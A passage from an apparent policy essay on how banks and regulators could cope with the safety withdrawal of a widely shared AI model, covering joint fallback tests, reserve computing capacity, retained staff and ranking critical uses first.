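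A fallback that works for one company may fail when every company needs it at once. Suppose ten banks each send 100 million requests a day to the same model and name the same rival as their fallback. If the rival can take on an extra 300 million a day, each bank's own test will succeed, but a real withdrawal would leave 700 million requests a day unanswered. Only a joint test would reveal the shortfall. According to the trade association UK Finance, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its operational tests, with an emphasis on disruption at several firms at once. UK Finance mentions one possible cause that is close to a safety withdrawal, the precautionary shutdown of a shared service.

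Reserved computing capacity would help, but idle chips are expensive. In the earlier example, closing the shortfall of 200 million requests would take a reserve equal to about 7 percent of the industry's workload. If the withdrawn model's chips could not be reused, the reserve would have to be 23 percent, so an agreement to hand over those chips is probably a better investment than a large reserve. Providers could use reserved chips for work they can interrupt, such as training new models, and switch them to serving customers in an emergency.

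Keeping trained staff is the best protection against the withdrawal of a whole class of models, but probably the hardest to maintain, because competitors that cut those jobs will have lower costs. A company can limit the expense by keeping people only for its essential services and having them occasionally do some of the work without AI. Regulators may have to require this where a failure would hurt others, since a bank's managers will not suffer all the harm if customers cannot make payments.

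Companies and regulators should also decide in advance which uses would get replacement capacity first. In a 2024 survey, British financial firms rated only about 16 percent of their third-party AI uses as highly material. If those uses made up the same share of requests in the example, they would need 160 million requests a day, which the rivals' spare capacity of 300 million could cover even without reusing any chips. The survey counted uses rather than requests, so the real share could be very different.

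NHTSA sent parts first to the vehicles most likely to injure someone. Ranking AI uses is more complicated because those in which a defect is most dangerous may also be those in which an outage does the most harm, such as urgent payments. These uses need the first tested substitutes and, if the defect allows any delay, should move to them before the model is switched off. The registers of critical AI services that the FSB suggests would help regulators identify these uses, but many authorities are still at an early stage of collecting such information.
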